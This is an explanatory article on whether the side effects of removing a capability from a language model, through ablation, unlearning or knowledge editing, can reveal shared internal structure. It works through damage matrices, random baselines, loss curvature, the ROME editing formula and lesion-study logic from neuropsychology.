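# Collateral damage from removing capabilities as a measure of shared structure in neural networks

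## How could side effects serve as a measurement of shared structure?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that someone wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so they acquire abilities that nobody added individually, such as French grammar or a working knowledge of viruses. A developer may want to remove an ability that could help somebody grow a pathogen before releasing a model, and a scientist may remove one only to see what stops working. In both cases, other abilities usually get worse as well, and researchers call this collateral damage.

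Collateral damage is usually considered a nuisance to minimize, but it may also carry information about shared structure. If removing a model's knowledge of virology harms its general biology but not its French, a natural guess is that virology and biology relied on some of the same machinery. Neurologists have long reasoned this way from brain injuries. This approach is appealing for artificial networks because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns and not what it learns. No blueprint shows which abilities have parts in common, but anyone with access to the model can remove capabilities and compare exam scores.

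### What a removal does to a network

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized open model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them, arranged in large tables (matrices), and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from those weights for a particular text, so they change with every input. A neuron, in this setting, is a single entry in a list of activations.

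The network computes in a sequence of a few dozen layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between word positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately and holds thousands of neurons. The residual stream, a running list of numbers, connects them all. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that every head and block reads from and adds its output to. Any part can therefore influence any later part. The five models in the paper's main experiments each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks combined, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so it matters a great deal which of these an experimenter treats as the "parts".

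Ablation switches off or replaces chosen parts of a network, such as neurons, attention heads or a direction in the activations, usually while the model runs and without changing its weights. The simplest version sets the chosen activations to zero. If a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, this can hurt the network's performance for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does, so some researchers substitute the neuron's average value instead. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, substitute the value the neuron would take on a near-identical question with a different answer ("86 + 16" in place of "86 + 15"). The choice does not always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads cut a Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of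 school maths problems, by about 41 per cent, while setting the same heads to their averages cut it by about 36 per cent. Permanent ablation, for instance by setting weights to zero in the stored model, is usually called pruning.

Unlearning is further training that makes a model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. The experimenter collects a forget set, which is text that carries the unwanted knowledge, and usually a retain set, text on which performance should hold up. A common recipe changes the weights so as to minimise

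loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text and λ sets how hard to push. Because of the minus sign, training makes predictions on the forget set worse. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, use a version that presses hardest on the words that the model predicts most confidently. They also use two methods of a different kind. Weight divergence regularization keeps training on the retain set while driving the weights away from where they started. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations at one chosen layer: on forget text it steers them towards a random direction, and on retain text it holds them to their old values.

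*Position* (2026), a paper about loose use of the term "machine unlearning", reserves it for removing the influence that a specified set of training data had on the model, including skills that grew out of the data without resembling it. By this stricter standard, wrong answers on the forget set do not show that the influence has been removed. The looser sense is enough for measuring side effects, as long as the diagonal of a results table is read as lost performance rather than proof that the capability is gone.

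Editing is a still smaller intervention, which changes a few weights to alter one fact or association, such as the city where a company has its head office. Li and Subramani warn that such methods may disturb other behaviour wherever the same weight matrix serves many tasks. Some side effects are desirable, since a good edit to the city should also correct the model's answer about which country the head office is in. An edit changes too little to remove a whole subject, but it raises the same question of what else was affected.

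### Four things that two skills can share

"Shared structure" could refer to at least four different things, and they need not go together.

In the most literal sense, all the skills in an ordinary language model share all its weights, because every text passes through the same matrices. Saying that two skills share weights is informative only if we rank the weights by how much each one matters to each skill and compare the tops of the two lists. Sharing is then a matter of degree and depends on where we set the cutoff. Removing one skill can also damage another even when their lists don't overlap. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned weights behind harmful answers after excluding those that scored high for ordinary tasks, and the pruned models still followed instructions somewhat worse.

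A network can also represent an idea as a pattern across many neurons, which is a direction in the space of possible activations (a set of such directions is a subspace). Suppose one skill sends its signal by raising two neurons together, and another by raising the first and lowering the second. Both skills use both neurons, but their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles, so a later layer can read either one without picking up the other. An experimenter who zeroes the first neuron damages both skills and may conclude that they share structure, even though erasing the direction (1, 1) from the same network would damage only the first skill.

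*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes how a layer of n dimensions can represent many more than n features, which is called superposition. With more feature directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so partial overlap is normal. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a normalised overlap of about 0.19 to 0.32 between the directions for hazardous knowledge and those for general usefulness, depending on the model and the subject.

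Two skills can also share a computational step. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than stepping through the calendar. It uses the same addition for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and 28 neurons in a single layer take part in all of them. This is among the clearest known cases of shared structure, because the tasks share the step, the neurons and their weights.

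Two tasks can share computation even when they have few neurons in common. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied seven tasks of a similar kind in a Qwen model. For each task, they identified a small set of neurons (a circuit) that accounted for most of one layer's contribution. For a typical pair of tasks, only about an eighth of the neurons found in either set were in both. They then switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, and replaced the missing activations with ones from the first task. Activations from a problem with the same step, such as two places forward, restored 0.65 more of the lost margin for the right answer than activations from a problem with a different step. So one skill could use another's intermediate result, even though counting shared neurons would have suggested that the tasks were mostly separate.

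The remaining kind of sharing lies outside the network, in the training text. Virology and immunology draw on many of the same facts, and the same web pages discuss both. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that loses virology and gets worse at allergies. Some of this damage is unavoidable because the subjects rest on the same knowledge. Some is incidental, since a method that trains against a text may suppress knowledge of two researchers whose names often appear together, even if their work is unrelated. Incidental damage could make the measurement misleading. Suppose a model had stored a fact twice, once for each subject, in separate places. Unlearning on text that uses the fact in both contexts could disable both copies, and the damage would look like shared structure even though the copies were separate.

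Representational sharing is reliance on the same weights, directions or steps inside the network. Many papers use "entanglement" for all of these. Wybitul and colleagues, for instance, include representations, processing pathways and parameters. A damage score is even less specific, because it measures only how much worse the model got. The cause could be overlapping weights, overlapping directions, a common step, or merely shared facts in the forget set. Separating these takes a second experiment, such as erasing a direction if the first experiment zeroed a neuron.

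### The damage matrix

An experimenter chooses a list of capabilities, each with its own set of test items. They remove each capability from a fresh copy of the trained model, so that damage from one removal does not carry over to the next, and test that copy on every capability, including the removed one. The losses form a square table, the damage matrix, with a row for each removal and a column for each test. The diagonal shows how much each removal damaged its own target. The other cells show collateral damage, and the proposal is to read a large value there as a sign that the row's capability and the column's capability share structure.

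Each cell in the table is the score before a removal minus the score after it. Rinberg and colleagues write this as U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c), where U is the score on concept c, θ is the original model and θ′ is the altered one. Li and Subramani use the accuracy that a model loses on task A when they ablate the parts that matter for task B. Han and colleagues fill in such a table for 46 tasks, from subject–verb agreement to judging whether an object floats. This gives 46 × 45 = 2,070 cells off the diagonal, and they average the results over six models.

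They leave out the diagonal, reasoning that ablating a task's own neurons would trivially hurt it. That seems reasonable for their purpose, which was to compare damage within a domain with damage across domains. But comparing one row with another requires the diagonal, because it shows how much of its target each removal took away.

The collateral damage ratio builds the diagonal in. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, who unlearned 100 small bodies of text in turn and tested each altered model on all of them, defined it as

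log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before) on the tested set, divided by log(perplexity after ÷ perplexity before) on the forget set.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Roughly, a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token (the word or word fragment that models read). The log of "after over before" is therefore the rise in that loss, and the whole expression divides the rise on the tested subject by the rise on the target. A ratio of 0 means that the loss on the tested subject did not change. A ratio of 1 means that it rose exactly as much as the loss on the target, which is what one would expect if the model had simply become worse at everything. Above 1, it rose more than the loss on the target. The ratio can also fall below 0 if the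 model improves on the tested subject.

### A worked example

In an invented example, removing virology from a model multiplies its perplexity by 4 on virology, 1.5 on general biology and 1.05 on French. Removing general biology multiplies perplexity by 4 on general biology and 3 on virology. The table gives these factors, with the collateral damage ratio in brackets.

| Removed capability (invented figures) | Tested: virology | Tested: general biology | Tested: French |
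|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | ×4 (1) | ×1.5 (0.29) | ×1.05 (0.04) |
| General biology | ×3 (0.79) | ×4 (1) | – |

The value in the biology cell of the top row is the natural logarithm of 1.5 divided by that of 4, or 0.405 ÷ 1.386 = 0.29. For French it is 0.049 ÷ 1.386 = 0.04, and for virology in the bottom row it is 1.099 ÷ 1.386 = 0.79.

On the proposed reading, virology shares some structure with general biology and almost none with French. (To argue that virology and French are separate, a neuropsychologist would want a double dissociation, with a second removal that impairs French and spares virology.) The two entries linking virology and biology differ widely, at 0.29 in one direction and 0.79 in the other. If the two subjects merely overlapped, with neither depending on the other, removing either one should impair the other about equally. The asymmetry suggests that virology rests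 on general biology, since a person can forget about viruses and still know most of biology, but can't do much virology without knowing what a cell is.

A crude model shows one way such figures could arise. Suppose the damage to a subject is proportional to the share of its structure that a removal takes away, and that biology has 103 arbitrary units of structure and virology has 38, with 30 common to both. Removing biology then takes 30 of virology's 38 units, or 0.79, while removing virology takes 30 of biology's 103, or 0.29. A small subject that lies mostly inside a large one therefore gives the same two numbers as a subject that can't function without another, and nobody could tell from the matrix alone which case applies.

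Still, the matrix can show that removing one subject damages a second more than removing the second damages the first, a difference that other measures of overlap lose. A common one is the Jaccard index, which divides the size of two sets' intersection by the size of their union. Here it is 30 ÷ 111 = 0.27, whichever subject one starts from. Han and colleagues compute both a damage table and a Jaccard table for their 46 tasks.

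Asymmetric damage occurs in real models. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a damage matrix for three tasks. Removing the components behind facts about countries left accuracy at or near 100 per cent in most cases. Removing the components behind a verb transformation task lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62 and 73 per cent. The paper's explanation is that the components it found for verbs were less specific to their task, which is more plausible than knowledge of countries depending on verbs. Researchers therefore have to rule out that one removal was less selective than the other before they treat an asymmetry as evidence of dependence.

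### Equal forgetting and a random baseline

Both removals in the invented example multiplied the target's perplexity by 4, but real methods differ in how much they raise it. In Su and colleagues' experiments, one algorithm multiplied perplexity on the forget set by almost 13 in one model, while two gentler algorithms multiplied it by between 1.05 and 1.65.

Dividing by the damage to the target corrects for the strength of the removal only if collateral damage grows in proportion to forgetting, and there is no particular reason why it should. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the experimenter had stopped the virology removal early, when perplexity was 1.5 times its old value on virology and 1.05 times on biology. The ratio would have been 0.12. Continuing the same removal until those figures reach 4 and 1.5 gives a ratio of 0.29. Anyone who compared the early run with a full-strength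 removal of some other subject would mistake a difference in removal strength for a difference in sharing. Very light removals are also unreliable because the denominator is close to zero. If perplexity on the forget set has risen by only 5 per cent, a chance rise of 2 per cent on an unrelated subject produces a ratio of 0.41.

The measured side effects also depend on when unlearning stops. Rinberg and colleagues tested models at eight stages of unlearning. Under RMU, accuracy fell steadily. Under another method, ELM (erasure of language memory), it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Two laboratories could therefore run the same method on the same model and report different side effects because one stopped sooner.

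The remedy is to measure the damage from every removal at the same point. Wybitul and colleagues do this across six models that differ in how much biology is mixed up with everything else. They compare how much the loss on retained text has risen when the loss on the forget set has risen by 0.4 (a factor of about 1.5 in perplexity), with both rises measured from each model's own starting values. They also stop a run once the model predicts biology slightly worse than a model that never trained on it. They argue that any further rise in loss reflects general breakage rather than the removal of knowledge.

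That stopping rule doesn't settle whether two capabilities have been forgotten equally, because "equal forgetting" has no single meaning. A fourfold rise in perplexity might bring a model down to the level of one that never studied virology. But a model that had never seen any French would have far more than four times the original perplexity on French, so the same factor there would leave much of the language in place. One can match rows by the factor or by how close each removal brings the model to complete ignorance, and these two methods will not always agree. Han and colleagues instead match the size of the cut, ablating the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for every task. This is simple and in one sense fair, but a skill that depends on a handful of neurons may lose nearly everything, while a skill spread over many loses little.

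Size also matters because removing almost any set of neurons will probably make a network a little worse at many things, whether or not they have anything in common with the target. A cell in the matrix therefore means little without knowing how much damage a random removal of equal size would do. Li and Subramani draw their random control from outside the task's circuit, with the same number of parts and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the damage beyond what the control causes. Desai and Pendharkar use twenty random sets and also match them for the strength of the neurons' activations.

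How much the correction changes depends on the case. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five selected attention heads lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 41 per cent, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6 per cent, so most of the effect is specific to the selected heads. The 6 per cent had a standard deviation of nearly the same size, which is a reason to draw more than one random set. The correction matters more in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025). Setting the 1 per cent of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon to their average values lowered performance by 7.88 per cent, averaged over the tests. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent, nearly three quarters as much. These figures all measure damage to the targeted ability. Effects on other abilities,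 off the diagonal, are usually smaller, and random damage can easily account for all of them.

The invented matrix needs the same correction. Suppose a random change of equal size multiplies perplexity on every subject by 1.05. Subtracting the logarithm of 1.05 from every rise in loss, including the targets' own, lowers the ratio for French from 0.04 to zero, which removes the faint link between virology and French. The other two ratios barely change, falling from 0.29 to 0.27 and from 0.79 to 0.78.

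For ablation, "equal size" means an equal number of parts of the same kind. Its meaning is less clear for unlearning, which makes small changes to a great many weights. One option is a random change that moves the weights equally far in total. Another is to run the same unlearning method on a random mixture of text, which is probably the stricter control because it also captures any harm from training a model to predict badly. Either way, each row of the table needs its own control. If virology takes a larger change than French to reach the same degree of forgetting, the random removal it is compared with must also be larger.

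## Why would removing one capability damage another?

Removing a capability changes numbers inside the network, and another capability gets worse if its computation depended on those numbers. We can use simple algebra to predict how much worse. The algebra also shows that the damage depends heavily on how the experimenter removes the capability, so the damage is weaker evidence of shared structure.

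### A small change to the weights

Take a trained model and some task B, say answering questions in French. Put all the weights in one long list, and let d be the list of changes that a removal makes to them. For small changes, the loss on B rises by about

g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

For each weight, the gradient g gives the rate at which B's loss rises as that weight increases. Multiplying each rate by the change in its weight and adding the results gives g·d, which is positive if the removal moves the weights uphill on B's loss and negative if it moves them downhill. The Hessian H measures the curvature of B's loss, which is how fast these rates change as the weights change. The term dᵀHd is large when the removal moves the weights across a narrow valley in B's loss, and close to zero when it moves them along the valley floor.

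Training lowers the loss until the gradient is nearly zero, so in a well-trained model the curvature term dominates. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), which studies networks that learn tasks in sequence, drops the gradient term for this reason. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) does the same after confirming from training losses and gradient sizes that the model was near a minimum. Without the gradient term, the rise in loss is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of d.

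The assumption is less safe for a language model, because training minimises the average loss over all the text. Only the average slope has to be zero, so the loss on French could still slope one way while the loss on biology slopes the other. If the slope for one subject balances the slope for everything else, a tiny step that raises the loss on that subject lowers the average loss on the rest. This is one way a very light removal could improve an untargeted capability. The effect doesn't last as the removal gets stronger, because doubling the change doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

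Curvature links damage to sharing because it indicates how much a capability relies on each weight. Suppose B's loss has a curvature of 4 along one weight and 0.01 along another. Changing the first weight by 0.5 raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, while changing the second by the same amount raises it by about 0.001. B therefore relies on the first weight and barely uses the second. If the removed capability, A, relies only on the first weight, any change that harms A must also harm B.

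When the slopes for A and B are both zero, the collateral damage ratio is dᵀH_B d ÷ dᵀH_A d. The length of d cancels, so for a fixed direction the ratio would not depend on the strength of the removal. Real removals are too large for this to hold. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) shows that the error in the approximation grows with the cube of the length of d. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) limits the analysis to a single training step or a short run of them. Unlearning a whole subject takes a much larger change, so the formula explains why shared structure leads to damage but does not predict the numbers in a damage matrix.

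Curvature of the loss can still serve as a rough guide to which weights a model uses for many texts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated it for the MLP weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, over about 20 million tokens. Average curvature is high along weight directions that the model uses for many texts and almost zero along those that matter to only a few passages, even if it is high for those passages. When they deleted the flattest directions in three layers, the model's exact recitation of memorised passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent.

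The same cut affected some abilities much more than others. The model's scores were 95 to 106 per cent of their original level on logical reasoning, 74 to 86 per cent on recalling facts, and 66 to 74 per cent on maths. On one school maths problem, it wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

### Erasing a direction

For directions in the activations, we can work out the damage exactly in a simple case. Suppose the network represents A along a direction a and B along a direction b, each of length one, with an angle t between them. B's signal has strength s, so it contributes s·b to the activations. Erasing a means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along a, which for B's signal has length s cos t. A later layer that reads along b then receives

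s − s cos²t = s sin²t.

B loses none of its signal at right angles, 25 per cent at 60 degrees, half at 45 degrees, and 75 per cent at 30 degrees.

An angle of 60 degrees would be a strong relationship in a real model. The activations of Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so erasing one random direction removes an average of 1/4,096 of B's signal, or about 0.02 per cent. Erasing 100 random directions at right angles to one another removes 2.4 per cent, which is the kind of background damage that a random control measures.

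B's signal can weaken without causing a wrong answer. Suppose it gives the right answer a score of 8, while the best wrong answer scores 5. After a 25 per cent drop in the signal, the right answer still wins by 6 to 5, but after a 75 per cent drop it scores only 2 and loses. If every question had these scores, accuracy would stay at 100 per cent until the signal had dropped by 37.5 per cent, then fall to zero. Cross-entropy loss would rise much earlier. With two possible answers, the 25 per cent drop lowers the probability of the right one from 0.95 to 0.73 and raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.31.

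Editing some facts in a language model can make it worse at weighing evidence about others. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, edited facts in language models and tested them on facts the edits had not touched. Each test measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered answer over a different answer in a document it was given. Among the quarter of decisions the model was most confident about, the error rate rose from 0.217 to 0.342. The overall error rate rose far less, and Anand estimates that accuracy understates the harm about threefold. One of the editing methods lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 0.6275 to 0.6050.

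### Two ways to remove the same capability

Suppose capability A needs parts 1 and 2 of a network, and capability B needs only part 2. For instance, A could be translating French medical records, which takes medical knowledge (part 1) and French (part 2), and B could be ordinary French conversation. Deleting part 1 removes only A, but deleting part 2 removes both capabilities.

Two laboratories could therefore remove the same capability from the same model and record opposite results in their damage matrices without either making a mistake. The damage to B measures how much the intervention overlaps with B, while A's structure determines only which interventions count as removing A.

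In the curvature experiment, Merullo and colleagues removed the weight directions behind memorised text, and arithmetic got worse. This doesn't establish that arithmetic and recitation share structure, because the experiment deleted all the flat directions in those layers together. Arithmetic could have had its own narrow directions, separate from the ones for recitation, and lost them at the same time. The tasks whose activations interacted most with the deleted directions did tend to lose the most, but that shows overlap with everything deleted rather than with recitation specifically. Rinberg and colleagues give another reason to doubt that collateral damage reveals shared structure. Eight ways of unlearning the same biology spread their damage differently, while the damage curves hardly changed from one base model to another.

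To learn about A and B themselves, an experimenter would have to find the removal of A that hurts B least. In the curvature formula, this means finding the change d that minimizes dᵀH_B d ÷ dᵀH_A d. For the medical translator, the least damage to French conversation is zero, since deleting the medical part is enough. In the other direction, the least damage is total, because the only way to remove French conversation is to delete part 2, and translation can't work without it. This asymmetry reflects real dependence rather than a careless choice of method.

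If even the least damaging way to remove A harms B, then B needs every essential part of A. But A and B can share structure even when the least damage is zero. For example, the translator and the conversationalist share all of part 2, but the least damage is still zero because A also has a part of its own, which can be removed without harming B.

Nobody can try every way of removing a capability, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on the least damage, and a better method may lower that limit. Researchers approximate the least damage by measuring how much performance on other capabilities they have to give up at each level of forgetting. They also need a rule for what counts as removal. A filter that refuses requests to translate medical records would not damage the model's French, but the model would still be able to translate them.

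A single removal that damages B can also be good evidence of sharing, if the experimenter shows that every deleted part had to be deleted to disable A. Suppose putting back any one of the deleted parts restores A. Each part then matters to A, so if B has failed, it must have depended on at least one of them. This check is feasible for a handful of attention heads but much harder for unlearning, which shifts billions of weights slightly.

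### Editing, where the overlap has a formula

Editing is the one kind of intervention for which we can calculate the spread to other facts in advance, at least within one layer. The standard method is ROME (rank-one model editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. An MLP block contains two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming activations into a pattern over the block's neurons, and the second, W, turns that pattern into an output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table. The neuron pattern at the last token of a subject's name is the key k, and the output Wk is the value, which holds what the model recalls about the subject. (Whether finding the layer that holds a fact actually helps to edit it is a separate dispute.)

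Suppose someone wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME records the key for "Space Needle", k₁, averaged over several random preceding texts. It then searches for a value v₁ that would make the model answer "Paris". Finally it changes W so that k₁ produces v₁, while altering the outputs for other keys as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The solution is

W_new = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ ÷ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁),

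where C is a matrix computed from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, recording which neuron patterns are common.

Now give the edited layer the key of a different fact, k₂. Subtracting the old output from the new one leaves

W_new k₂ − Wk₂ = p × (v₁ − Wk₁), with p = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ ÷ k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁.

The edit moves the second fact's output in the same direction as the edited fact's output, but p times as far. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive this coefficient in *Knowledge in Superposition* and note that it measures overlap between the two facts' keys after "whitening", a rescaling that stops common neuron patterns from dominating the comparison. The coefficient is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for a key at right angles to it after whitening, in which case the edit does no harm.

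In a toy layer with two neurons, let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the edited fact have key k₁ = (2, 1), so that k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁ = 4/4 + 1 = 2. For a second fact with key (0, 1), p is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, so its output moves half as far as the edited fact's. For a third fact with key (2, −1), p is (4/4 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, so its output doesn't change, even though the cosine of the angle between its raw key and k₁ is 0.6. The two keys are similar mainly because they share a very common pattern, which C⁻¹ gives less weight.

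If we reverse the first pair and edit the fact with key (0, 1), the output for (2, 1) moves by 1 ÷ 1, the full distance. The overlap in the numerator is the same in both directions, but the denominator differs. This is another way damage can be asymmetric without either fact depending on the other.

Hu and colleagues calculated the overlap, p, for every pair among 128 facts in eleven models. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, editing the native language of Patrick Rambaud would shift the output for Pierre Trabaud 0.97 times as far as the output for Rambaud. For the reverse edit, the figure was 0.90. The overlap between two Nokia phones was 0.61. Overlaps were closer to zero in larger models. In GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model from 2021, the overlap between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, a sports car, was 0.13.

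Some pairs in GPT-J had an overlap of 1.00, including "Mac OS X 10.1" with "Windows 8.1" and the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky with the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues attribute this to related content. A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token. The key is computed at the name's last token, and GPT-J's first MLP block runs in parallel with its first attention block, so the first-layer key contains no information from earlier words. Two names with the same last token therefore have the same key, whatever they refer to. ROME edits middle layers, where the keys include more context, so the first-layer figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for predicting the effects of an edit.

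The formula implies that editing one fact about a subject can damage others. ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so the Space Needle's city and its height have nearly the same key, and p is close to 1. Editing either one therefore moves the output for both by about the same amount. After an edit to the city, the model can still recall the height only if the new value v₁ encodes it. ROME's search for v₁ penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", but this penalty may not protect much else.

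The side effects of repeated edits also add up. If each of 1,000 edits shifted an unrelated fact by 0.02 times the size of a typical edit, all in the same direction, the total shift would be 20 times that size. If the shifts had random signs, the total would be about 0.6 times that size (0.02 × √1,000). Hu and colleagues find that the overlaps centre on zero, which suggests growth closer to the slower rate. They still saw GPT-J's confidence in unrelated facts fall gradually over a long series of ROME edits, until the model could no longer recall them.

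### What happens to neighbouring facts

Early evidence suggests that editing one fact about a subject can damage others, as the formula implies. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests both facts that should change after an edit and facts that should not. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, his siblings' professions may change, but his mother should stay the same. Of the subject's other facts that GPT-2 had answered correctly before the edit, between 34 and 39 per cent survived, depending on the editing method.

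Some of this loss occurs even without changing the weights. Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt ("Imagine that ...") and leaving the model unchanged. For popular subjects, a LLaMA model then kept 78 per cent of the facts that should have stayed, compared with 21 per cent under ROME. A fair estimate of the damage from ROME would have to allow for the roughly one-fifth of answers that went wrong with the prompt alone.

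Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict which facts an edit would affect by comparing the facts' gradients. They reasoned that an edit moves the weights along the first fact's gradient, so its effect on the second fact depends on the dot product of the two gradients. Gradient similarity correlated strongly with the wanted changes (up to 0.85). It also accounted for some strange failures. After an edit making Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the plain and negated statements were very similar.

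Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change for facts that should have stayed the same, which are the facts that matter for collateral damage. The loss expansion may explain this. When a model already knows a fact well, it is near a minimum of the loss on that fact, where the slope is small and the change in loss depends mainly on the curvature.

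Similarity between activations has predicted the side effects of editing a fact better than similarity between gradients. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) computes the cosine between the activations for each pair of facts, taken about a third of the way through the model. Across five editing methods and three models, its rank correlation with the size of the side effects was between about 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. Side effects were minimal below a cosine of about 0.7 and rose sharply above it. Many of the close pairs involved different subjects. In GPT-J, one cluster of 1,149 facts covered 397 subjects, and nearly 88 per cent of its links connected facts about different subjects.

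These correlations are probably somewhat high. Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of side-effect sizes, which makes a correlation stronger than it would be among random pairs. They also counted any change in the model's output, including improvements. For Llama 3, they report correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 in one set of results and 0.62 to 0.71 in another, apparently for the same quantity.

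Overlap in the activations seems close to necessary for damage, but it is not sufficient. When similarity was low, an edit almost always had little or no side effect. But changing Denmark's capital to London barely affected the model's prediction that Sweden's is Stockholm, even though the two facts had a cosine similarity of 0.88. In the toy layer, an edit also left a fact with a fairly similar raw key unchanged.

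Newer editing methods are designed to avoid this damage. One of them, AlphaEdit, applies the least-damage idea to a single matrix by allowing only changes that leave the layer's output unchanged for a stored collection of keys. Even so, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-J, AlphaEdit disturbed 71 per cent of the neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same. The average over five methods was 65 per cent, and on average only 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did change.

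The guarantee covers only the stored keys, and adding more of them can't protect other facts about the same subject. If two facts have the same key, no change to the matrix can alter the output for one and preserve it for the other. In this narrow case, the least damage possible within the layer is large because the facts genuinely share structure. Huang and colleagues also found that edits disturbed more facts when those facts' keys were closer to the edited key or densely packed together. They didn't manipulate the keys, so this is a correlation.

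### Damage to general abilities

Most tests of editing check other facts of the same kind as the edited ones. *Moir* (2026) argues that such tests can't detect a collapse elsewhere, and describes an earlier case where one round of edits to under one per cent of a LLaMA model's weights brought its accuracy on other kinds of task close to zero. Anand found a similar collapse after 1,000 successive edits with the editing methods' published settings. Three of five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, although the edits all succeeded and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no damage.

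The damage depends greatly on where the edit is made. *MedKIT* (2026) compares ways of giving models new medical knowledge. Editing the weights caused strong spillover to nearby facts and a broad loss of other abilities, while looking up the new facts in an external store caused almost none of either. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes edits into a separate table of memory entries for short word sequences, and penalizes large changes to frequently used entries. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks.

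The kind of model may also matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no observable loss of general ability after editing the weights of models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The tests measured accuracy on six benchmarks, so they could have missed a loss within the safety margin.

The near-zero damage from outside stores is weak evidence of how cleanly a capability could be removed. *Moir* points out that methods that don't change the weights can't truly remove information. The old fact is still in the model, and anyone who bypasses the store can retrieve it.

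## What did lesion studies of brains and small networks show about this inference?

Neurologists were inferring the brain's structure from damage long before language models existed. Unlike researchers who study those models, they couldn't choose where the damage fell or test a second injury on the same brain in its original state. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study brain injuries to learn how the normal mind works, dealt with these limits mainly by comparing patients with opposite impairments. Researchers later applied the same reasoning to small neural networks, a logic circuit and a microprocessor, where they could check their conclusions against the actual structure.

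### Two readers with opposite problems

An English reader can pronounce "mint" by applying the usual spelling rules, but has to learn the pronunciation of "pint" separately. For a made-up word such as "slint", the reader has to rely on the rules. Patient KT read every regular word and every made-up word correctly, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Patient WB read 90 per cent of real words but couldn't read even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, uses these two patients as a classic example of a double dissociation.

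KT's scores alone are a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. This is weak evidence for separate systems, because irregular words may be harder to read. In a double dissociation, a second patient shows the opposite pattern. Difficulty can't explain both cases, because irregular words would have to be harder than made-up words for KT and easier for WB. The traditional conclusion is that reading has two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. On this account, KT's injury damaged the look-up route and WB's damaged the rule-based route.

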